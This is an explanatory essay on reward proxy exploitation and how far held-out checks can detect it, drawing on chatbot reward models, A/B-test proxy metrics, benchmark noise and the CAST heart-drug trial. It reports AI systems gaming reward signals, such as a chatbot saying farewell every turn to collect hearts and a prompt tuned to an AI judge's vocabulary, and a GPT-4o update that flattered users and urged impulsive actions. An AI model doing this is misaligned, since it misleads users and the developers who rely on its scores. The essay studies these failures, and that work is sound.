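# Reward proxy exploitation and whether held-out validation can detect it

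## Targets, proxies and held-out measures

When something is too noisy, slow or expensive to measure repeatedly, people often optimise a proxy, a steadier quantity that tends to move with it. Developers of AI chatbots do this routinely. They collect human judgements of a chatbot's answers, train a second model (a *reward model*) to predict those judgements, and then adjust the chatbot until its answers get high predicted scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that they do so because true human preferences are "expensive, noisy, and hard to observe". This often works, but a chatbot can also score highly in ways that the designers of the score never intended. Developers therefore test the result on data, measures or people that played no part in the optimisation. Whether such a test reveals the problem depends mostly on what it measures.

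### A chatbot trained for hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart emoji, a "Love" reaction, on an answer they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used these hearts to make users more satisfied. The team couldn't measure satisfaction directly, but hearts were correlated with retention, which the company cared about. When the share of hearted answers on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained a model on a million logged answers to predict the probability of a heart. The team then trained the chatbot to produce answers that this model scored highly, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The heart score had a weight of 0.1 in a moderate version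 and 0.3 in an aggressive version.

The team then tested the chatbots on a fresh set of users, randomly assigning each person to the old version or one of the new ones. Each version received at least a million prompts. Judged by hearts alone, both new versions were better than the old one, with hearts up 9.7% for the moderate version and 28% for the aggressive one.

In the transcripts, the word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of the aggressive version's responses, up from 0.72% before, and in some conversations the chatbot said farewell at every turn, whatever the user typed. This happened because people tend to heart the closing message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The helpfulness score, from a reward model fitted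 to expert annotators' judgements, fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one.

In this case user satisfaction is the *target*, the quantity the team wanted to improve, and the heart score is the *proxy*, the measure the team optimised instead. The needless farewells are *proxy exploitation* because they raise the proxy through its errors without improving the target. When the proxy is a reward signal in training, researchers call this *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward itself is flawed, as with the farewells, and cases where the reward is reasonable but a bug or gap in the training environment lets the system bypass the task.

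*Overoptimisation* is optimisation carried past the point where further gains on the proxy lower the target. The term, as applied to reward models, comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Meta's aggressive version may not have reached that point. Nobody measured satisfaction itself, and Han and colleagues attribute the lower helpfulness score partly to a fixed amount of optimisation, more of which went to hearts. Some of the 28% increase may also reflect greater satisfaction, since the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone could be what people wanted.

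Exploitation can occur without overoptimisation, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Wahi's working sign of overoptimisation is a proxy that rises while independently assessed quality falls, but exploitation can also leave quality unchanged. In one production system that Wahi reports, a prompt change raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its task, did not change. A proxy's errors cause harm only if they favour some behaviours over others. Adding the same constant to every score makes all the scores wrong, but it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged and gives optimisation nothing to exploit.

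Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In that wording, "target" means the thing people optimise, which here is the proxy. Later writers have distinguished four mechanisms behind the law.

### Why this differs from overfitting

*Overfitting* is a much older problem in machine learning. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples and so does worse on new ones. The standard check is to score the model by the same measure on *held-out data*, meaning cases not used in training. If the score is high on the training cases and drops on the held-out ones, the model has overfitted.

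Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overfitting from overoptimisation. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores use the same measure and differ only in the cases they cover. In overoptimisation, the model improves on the proxy in both old and new cases, and the problem is the metric itself. For example, a chatbot that has learned to close every conversation warmly will do so with new users too, and they will also give it hearts.

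| | Score on training cases | Same score on fresh cases | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | rises | rises | rises |
| Overfitting | rises | stalls or falls | stalls or falls |
| Overoptimisation | rises | rises | falls |

Held-out data can distinguish overfitting from real improvement and overoptimisation, but cannot distinguish those two from each other, because their rows differ only in the last column. Experience with reward models is consistent with this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that optimising against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's own score, while human preference improves only for an initial period and then often regresses.

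The Meta case is more complicated because two links connected the training to satisfaction. A model predicted hearts, and hearts stood in for satisfaction. Running the optimised chatbot on new prompts and scoring its answers with the same predictor would test neither link. Counting hearts from live users tests the first, since it would expose answers that the predictor scores highly but that get few hearts. That link held up, but the second was weak, and counting hearts from more users could not have tested it.

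A more serious case of this occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had added a reward signal made from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update. Within days it became clear that the model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company later attributed the problem to several changes in combination, so the thumbs signal was probably only part of the cause. Still, the A/B test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences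 and usage patterns, and new users who enjoy agreement will reward it just as earlier users did in the training data.

### Three kinds of check, and what they cost

Testing on fresh cases under the same measure is the weakest check, and usually the easiest to run. YouTube trains a model to predict how viewers would answer a satisfaction survey, and holds back some of the real answers to see whether the predictions match them. This leaves slightly less data for training. Checking with live users takes more data. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts for Meta's old chatbot and about 1,280 for the aggressive version, a clear difference. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval around the 9.7% gain ran from under 1% to almost 19%. So even for this weakest check, a million prompts were only just enough to show that the gain existed.

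A stronger check uses a *held-out measure*, a different measure of the target that is kept out of the optimisation. This could be retention, another survey question, expert testing or a reading of the transcripts. Meta found the farewells by reading transcripts, though Han and colleagues call the method "not scalable" and say it lacks the coverage to catch finer changes. A slight decline in factual accuracy would be much harder to find by eye than a conspicuous "Bye", and the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

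A different measure sometimes confirms the gain. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches a user's interests. The model is trained on answers to a one-question survey, and its score adjusts how videos rank in the feed. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. These results cover new cases but use the same measure the model was trained on. Retention also improved, and exploiting the survey question would have no obvious way of bringing people back to the app. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, which is weaker evidence because recommendation systems generally optimise engagement already. This is Meta's account of its own product, but a real improvement should produce results like these.

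A held-out measure that follows the target can be hard to find, and its results often take time to collect. The second-week retention figures in the hearts study took two weeks to collect for each user, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are much harder to model. The choice of survey question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) found that a survey measure of what users intend to do in future predicted next-day retention better than surveys of immediate satisfaction or records of engagement did. A held-out measure also has its own errors, and where it shares an error with the proxy (a *shared error*), it will give good scores to the resulting faults instead of detecting them.

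The strongest check is to measure the target itself carefully. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) illustrate how to do this for good personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one of their two preregistered experiments, 800 people each discussed a past quarrel of their own for eight rounds with an AI model, which the researchers had set up either to take the user's side readily or not to. Afterwards, those who had talked to the sycophantic model reported feeling 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship than those who had talked to the other model. They also rated the model's responses about 9% higher in quality. A team that tested both models on new users but collected only these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model, even though it was the worse adviser.

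Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found much the same with everyday tasks. They gave one model four sets of instructions. Under repeated pushback on factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. In two user studies, with 200 and 198 people, participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the plain version and the most sycophantic one. The accuracy figures come from a benchmark and the ratings from conversations on other subjects, so participants were not directly penalizing correct answers. Even so, their ratings did not reflect the large differences in reliability.

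Experiments like these need several hundred recruits for a single comparison, and they cover only a narrow range of uses. Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels, and recorded what people intended to do rather than what they did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* identifies the cost of human preference labels as a major obstacle even to studying overoptimization. Wahi warns that the independent assessment is also imperfect, and that a study should state what the assessment measures instead of treating it as infallible. I would apply that warning to every careful measurement.

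### Why almost every proxy is exploitable in principle

Checks would matter less if a team could choose a proxy that leaves nothing to exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when that is possible. Their analysis concerns *policies*. A policy is the rule by which a system picks its actions or outputs; for a language model it amounts to a probability for every possible answer. Write J_proxy(π) for the average proxy reward that policy π earns, and J_true(π) for the average true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

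J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a team can keep raising it without lowering the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2) but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is still incomplete, but it is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. No policy can then score higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value.

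The proxy stops being safe once the robot can randomize which rooms it cleans. If a robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, its proxy reward is 0.9 and its true value is 1.9. Switching to the attic alone raises the proxy to 1 and cuts the true value to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. When the available policies include some policy and every small variation on it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value under each reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so each value has a fixed direction of steepest increase. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other.

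Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the small correction that this guarantee fails when the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A single reversal makes a proxy hackable, even if it is between two policies that no training run would ever reach, and the definition does not depend on how much true reward is lost. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. In an experimental study they cite, Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand in nine settings, and optimisation led to hacking in five. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it does not establish how often or how badly a given proxy will fail. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train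 a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

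## Why a stable proxy can beat a noisy target

Teams use proxies despite these risks because measurements of the target can mislead them too. Suppose a streaming company runs an A/B test to find out whether a redesign keeps people subscribed, showing the redesign to one random group of users and the old version to another. Most changes affect subscriptions so little that chance differences between the groups are larger than the effect. If the company launches every change that appears to raise subscriptions, many of its launches will do nothing or do harm. Clicks respond more readily, so chance distorts the comparison less, but extra clicks don't always lead to extra subscriptions. The company has to choose between a measure with a lot of random error (*noise*) and one with a consistent error (*bias*), and the better choice depends on how much data it has.

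### Proxy quality

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, put this trade into one formula. Every A/B test has a true effect on the target and a true effect on the proxy, meaning the effects that would appear with unlimited users. The company sees neither. It has only an estimate of the effect on the proxy, and must decide from that. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore define *proxy quality* as the correlation, across many tests, between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the target. It works out as

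proxy quality = r / √(1 + N/S).

Here r is the *latent correlation*, which is how closely the true effects on the proxy follow the true effects on the target. N is the noise variance, the variance in a single test's result that comes from which users ended up in which group. It is inversely proportional to the number of users. S is the signal variance, which is how much the true effects on the proxy differ from one test to the next. If few product changes move a metric, its S is small and even a little noise hides the effects.

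The formula also applies to the target itself, whose latent correlation with itself is 1. The table compares a target whose noise variance is nine times its signal variance with a proxy that has a latent correlation of 0.6 and a noise ratio of 0.25. It gives the quality of each in a test of ordinary size and in one with 100 times as many users. The last column gives the probability that the measured effect has the same sign as the true effect on the target, which is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π if all the quantities are normally distributed with mean zero.

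| Measure | Latent correlation | Noise ratio | Quality | Right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, ordinary test | 1 | 9 | 0.32 | 60% |
| Proxy, ordinary test | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 68% |
| Target, 100 times the users | 1 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 91% |
| Proxy, 100 times the users | 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0.60 | 70% |

In the ordinary test, a team that wants to improve the target does better by using the proxy and ignoring its measurement of the target. The target measurement becomes the better guide at about 4.7 times the original number of users, so it is the better choice with 100 times as many. Extra users help the proxy very little because noise isn't its main source of error. Its quality can't exceed 0.6 with any number of users, so it will still indicate the wrong direction in roughly three out of ten tests.

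Estimating r is difficult because nobody observes the true effects. Correlating the measured effects gives the wrong answer because both measurements come from the same users. If the treatment group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, clicks and visits will both look better, and the proxy will seem to predict the target even though chance caused both increases. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the noise in many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the target. In an example they made with invented data, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the noise has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise variance is twice the signal variance. The raw correlation is then 0.53, more than double the true one. To correct for this, they use the known noise in each past test to fit a statistical model that separates noise from variation in the true effects.

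The researchers tried the method on 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system, each with roughly a million to a hundred million users. They looked for the highest-quality weighted average of three short-term metrics that experts thought relevant to long-term satisfaction. The larger the test, the more weight goes to metrics that are noisy but closely related to the target. The researchers fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the rest, repeating this so that each quarter was held out once. The combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, against 0.279 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single metric.

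A quality of 0.302 is still low. By the arithmetic in the table, a proxy of that quality gets the sign right about 60% of the time. Many of the errors would involve true effects close to zero, where a wrong decision does little harm, but a company making decisions this way relies on being right on average over many launches. Tripuraneni and colleagues also counted how often the proxy and the target led to the same decision. They note that this part of their evaluation is weaker because they had to use the noisy measurement of the target, as nothing better existed.

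### Combining the proxy with the target

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off at Google in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, where the target was the number of daily active users. They compared 70 candidate metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system, measuring each metric's sensitivity (how often it showed a statistically significant effect) and its correlation with the target at the end of the experiment. Metrics that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. The target's own short-term value was the most closely correlated with its long-term value, but it was also the least sensitive.

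No combination of metrics maximizes both sensitivity and correlation, so the researchers computed the *Pareto optimal* combinations, those whose sensitivity can't be increased without reducing correlation. They used one of these for six months, in more than 500 further experiments. This proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term target. When the long-term target showed a significant effect, the proxy had detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term target.

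In those 500 experiments, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction to the long-term target. In other analyses, Zito and colleagues have seen such reversals in under 1% of experiments. Reversals can only show up when the target moves significantly, so the rate among those experiments must be higher than the overall rate. When the long-term result was neutral, changes that the proxy favoured still improved the target on average, which is encouraging, although that average can include some harmful launches.

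They advise teams to try a better experiment before turning to a proxy. A larger or longer test, or one restricted to users who encountered the change, reduces the noise in the target without introducing bias.

A team that measures both quantities in the same test doesn't have to choose one of them. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes a method used at Netflix that averages the two. ("North star" is the industry's name for the target metric.) If P̂ is the measured effect on the proxy and Ŷ the measured effect on the target, the team decides by

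Ẑ = aP̂ + (1 − a)Ŷ,

launching the change when Ẑ is significantly above zero. Chou chooses the weight a to maximise the total improvement in the target that results from these launches. A close approximation, once tests are reasonably large, makes the weights proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) · 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

The matrix Σ records how the true effects on the two metrics vary and move together across tests, and Γ holds the covariance of each metric's true effect with the target's. Ω records the noise per user, n is the number of users in each group, and z is the threshold for significance, 1.645 in Chou's simulations. In a very large test the noise term 2Ω/n vanishes, so all the weight goes to the target, because Γ is the target's column of Σ. In smaller tests the noise term reduces the weight on the noisier metric. A stricter threshold has the same effect as a smaller test, since a team that launches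 only on extreme results gains more from precision.

Chou simulated programmes of 100 tests, with 1,000 to 20,000 users per group. In the baseline case, where the true effects on the proxy and the target had a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the proxy 93% of the weight at 1,000 users and 11% at 20,000. These weights multiply raw effects, and the proxy's effects in the simulation were typically ten times as large as the target's, so the proxy matters more than the 11% suggests. The blended rule produced more total improvement than either metric alone at every group size.

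The simulation also exposed a danger in relying on the proxy alone. Chou looked at changes with no true effect on the target. A team judging by the target would launch 5% of them by mistake, the rate set by the significance threshold. A team judging by the proxy would launch many more, and its error rate would rise with the size of the test. With Chou's baseline settings, that rate works out at about 28% for 1,000 users per group and 45% for 20,000. It rises because a larger test more reliably detects real movements in the proxy, even though these movements have no value. The blended rule avoids the worst of this because it gives the target more weight as the test grows.

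At Netflix, Chou applied the method to 15 A/B tests with 50 variants in total, using plays as the target and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of the variants had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best weighting used clicks alone. At the typical 5 million, it was 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million it was about 90% plays. Clicks alone gave a better expected return than plays alone even in the largest tests, and the blend was better than both. These returns are calculated from a model fitted to the 15 tests, which assumes that future tests will resemble them.

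Chou also concludes that a company with a limited number of users should run many small tests if its proxy is excellent, and fewer, larger tests if its proxy is poor.

### Smoother benchmarks for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they choose training data. Training a large model on each candidate dataset would cost too much, so they train small models, compare them on a benchmark and assume that the ranking will hold at a larger size. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied how often this assumption is correct, using 465 models and 30 benchmarks. Their main measure, *decision accuracy*, is the share of dataset pairs for which the small models rank in the same order as the large ones; random guessing would score 50% on average.

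They measured a benchmark's signal by how widely different models' scores spread, and its noise by how much one model's score fluctuates between saved versions near the end of training. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, roughly as the formula for proxy quality implies. Neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone.

Most benchmarks score a model by *accuracy*, the share of questions it gets right. Accuracy is a coarse measure for small models on hard problems. Two models that fail nearly all the problems can get almost the same score, with the remaining difference due to chance, even if one comes considerably closer to the right answers. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with *bits-per-byte*, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length. This measure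 improves when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, even if it would still answer incorrectly.

They then used models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. When they averaged all 30 benchmarks, switching from accuracy to bits-per-byte raised decision accuracy from 77.0% to 83.7%. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy had been almost useless for choosing between datasets, giving the right decision only 51% of the time, while bits-per-byte gave it 90% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, the switch raised the figure from 46% to 76.7%.

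Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks but fell slightly on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 73.3% to 72.7%. The team also tried to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from the results of smaller models. Switching to bits-per-byte reduced the prediction error on 73% of benchmarks, but raised it from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test. So a smoother measure is usually easier to extrapolate, with some large exceptions.

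These results concern consistency more than usefulness. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same measure to rank both the small models and the large ones, so the 90% on Minerva MATH means that bits-per-byte at the small size predicts bits-per-byte at the large size. It doesn't establish that the dataset chosen this way produces a model that solves more problems. In the formula for proxy quality, the study shows that the noise ratio falls, but the latent correlation with real ability needs separate evidence.

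Some of the noise can be removed without changing the measure. In a separate comparison, averaging the scores of the last few saved versions of each model, small and large, raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Leaving out unreliable questions also helped, and 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, gave better decisions than the whole test. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most labelling errors in an earlier audit, half were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio.

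Reward models rest on the same trade between noise and bias.

### The heart-drug trial and the surrogate paradox

Medicine has used proxies for much longer, calling them *surrogates*, and relying on one of them led to many deaths. People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect that they would also prevent deaths.

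Extra heartbeats made a convenient proxy because a recorder worn by the patient can count them, whereas deaths are rare and take months to accumulate. In a pilot study that began in 1982, researchers gave 500 patients one of four drugs or a placebo. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by the software company Veeva, the study was too small to determine whether any of the drugs affected mortality. With five equal groups of 100 and a death rate of about 3%, each group would have had around three deaths, and a difference of two or three between groups could easily be due to chance.

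The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was large enough to count deaths. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the trial began by testing the proxy, suppression of extra heartbeats. Doctors recruited 2,309 patients who had had a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They then tried to suppress the beats with one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine. This worked in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients, who had all responded on the proxy, entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo.

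After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), causing one extra death for about every 22 people treated. The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests, but there were 33 of these events among patients on the drugs and 9 among those on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

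The trial continued with moricizine as CAST-II, which also ended early, after excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). CAST's results apply directly only to patients like those it enrolled, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later extended them too readily to people with other heart conditions.

Statisticians call this pattern the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives these heart drugs as a notable example. The drugs would have looked just as good with a perfect count of every patient's heartbeats, so noise did not cause the failure.

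The most natural explanation for the added deaths in CAST is that the drugs had a harmful effect that didn't act through the extra beats. The beats may accompany sudden death without causing it. If a damaged heart produces both, suppressing the beats would leave the damage untouched, which would explain why the drugs failed to save lives but not why they increased deaths. If suppression had prevented one death per hundred patients, for instance, the drugs' other effects would have had to cause between five and six to produce the difference observed in CAST. The trial did not establish which mechanism was responsible.

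The surrogate paradox can occur even when the surrogate causes the outcome. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that a treatment can improve the surrogate on average, and the surrogate can improve the outcome on average, while the treatment worsens the outcome on average. This can happen because the averages may come from different people. For example, a drug might suppress harmless extra heartbeats in 90 of 100 patients but provoke more of the dangerous extra beats that the other ten have. The average number of extra beats falls, and preventing extra beats would save lives, but the drug causes deaths, entirely through its effect on the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, a review of possible surrogates for brain disease, lists this as one of three dangers to consider before trusting a surrogate, along with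 a common cause and a harmful direct effect.

Researchers have looked for conditions under which the paradox cannot occur. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out a sufficient set, assuming that higher values are better for both the surrogate and the outcome:

- in the treated and untreated groups alike, people with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes;
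- for any level of the surrogate, at least as many treated as untreated people exceed it;
- among people with the same surrogate value, the treated do better than the untreated.

The heart drugs may have had a harmful direct effect, which would violate the last condition. To find out, researchers would have to compare deaths among treated and untreated patients with equally few extra beats, but the point of using the surrogate was to avoid counting deaths.

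Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that this difficulty is general. Researchers can check the conditions in an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. To apply the result to a new study that measured only the surrogate, they must assume that the relation between the two has stayed the same. Hsiao and colleagues propose testing how much depends on that assumption by randomly altering the relation fitted in the earlier study by limited amounts, then calculating the new treatment's effect on the outcome under each version. If small alterations make the predicted effect harmful, the surrogate result deserves little confidence. Researchers must still judge how large an alteration is plausible.

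Drugs approved on favourable surrogate results can turn out well or badly for patients. US regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance for its effect on blood glucose, and results two years later showed fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease. They approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but Hsiao and colleagues report that it later proved to have no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

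The A/B-testing methods depend on a similar assumption, that the next product change will resemble earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work badly where conditions change quickly. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months, and they recommend keeping a group of users on the old version through a series of launches based on the same proxy. The effects of the launches accumulate in everyone else, so the total can become large enough to measure on the target even when each launch's effect was too small. Long-running comparisons of this kind have caught some slightly harmful launches at Google.

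## How a reward model stands in for noisy human judgement

People who judge a chatbot's answers often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier choices. A reward model is trained on thousands of these judgements to score answers, and it gives the same answer the same score every time. Combining so many judgements removes much of their random error, but any error that most judges share stays in the score.

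### From comparisons to a score

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers take a language model that can already follow instructions and have it write two answers to each of many prompts. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair. The developers then fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, so that the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Finally, they train the original language model (the policy) to write answers that score highly.

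To turn choices into scores, developers generally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers y to another answer y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same prediction.

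Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make people's choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B. If 69 people out of 100 choose A, the total penalty is lowest when A scores 0.8 more than B. The gap between the scores therefore depends on how much people disagree. In practice, developers usually collect only one or a few judgements of each of many pairs. Because a single model scores all the pairs, it combines information from similar ones.

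Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a typical version of the last stage. At each training step the policy writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it scored below. Their dialogue experiments ran for 100 steps, or 51,200 answers. The training objective also includes a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy.

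If this optimisation worked perfectly, each answer's new probability would be proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β = 1, the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's in the example would be 2.2 times what it was before. A simpler alternative, *best-of-n*, leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

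### How much people disagree

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". People who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the noise comes from each person's own inconsistency.

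How often people agree with each other depends heavily on the question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on 300 general comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relabelled a set of comparisons using language models guided by people, and the new labels matched the original human ones on 87% of objective items and 77% of subjective ones.

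Published figures can also show more agreement than the raw judgements had. *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset for training reward models, measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 at first and 0.706 in the final data. *HelpSteer2* made several improvements in between, but it also collected up to five ratings of each answer and kept only the three that agreed most, which raises kappa by removing dissenting ratings. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports a kappa of 0.890. Both use a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements far more than small ones, so neither figure is comparable with the 68% above.

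### What fitting removes and what it keeps

Random mistakes mostly increase the amount of data a reward model needs. Suppose that 90% of careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B, but inattention flips a fifth of all labels. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). The fitted gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.0, but with enough comparisons the model will still reliably score A higher.

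A model can track the consensus of human judges better than an individual judge does. In the persuasion study, a language model judge matched the majority of human judges 72.0% of the time. Comparing this with the 56.0% agreement between pairs of people overstates the model's advantage, because a majority is less noisy than one person. *STATe-of-Thoughts* therefore also removed one person at a time and compared both that person and the model with the remaining judges. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining judges at least as often as the removed person did.

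Collecting more data doesn't remove a bias that judges share. Suppose that when a user states a false belief, 60% of judges prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects the mistake. With 25 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 41% to 79%, so the developers can't tell whether there is a bias. With 2,500 comparisons, it runs from 58% to 62%. The reward model will then score agreement about 0.4 higher than correction, and more data from the same kind of judges will only estimate that gap more precisely.

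Even inconsistency may not be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people who err at random would also flip some narrow majorities, but it shouldn't shift the averages this much. Some annotators also disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, not because any of them made an error. Fitting a single score to their answers then favors the larger or more emphatic group and treats the rest as noise.

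### Cues that accompany good answers

A reward model can also go wrong even when every judge picks the better answer. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that a judge weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity, but records only which answer won. The reward model has to infer why it won, and can attribute the win to any feature that tends to accompany better answers.

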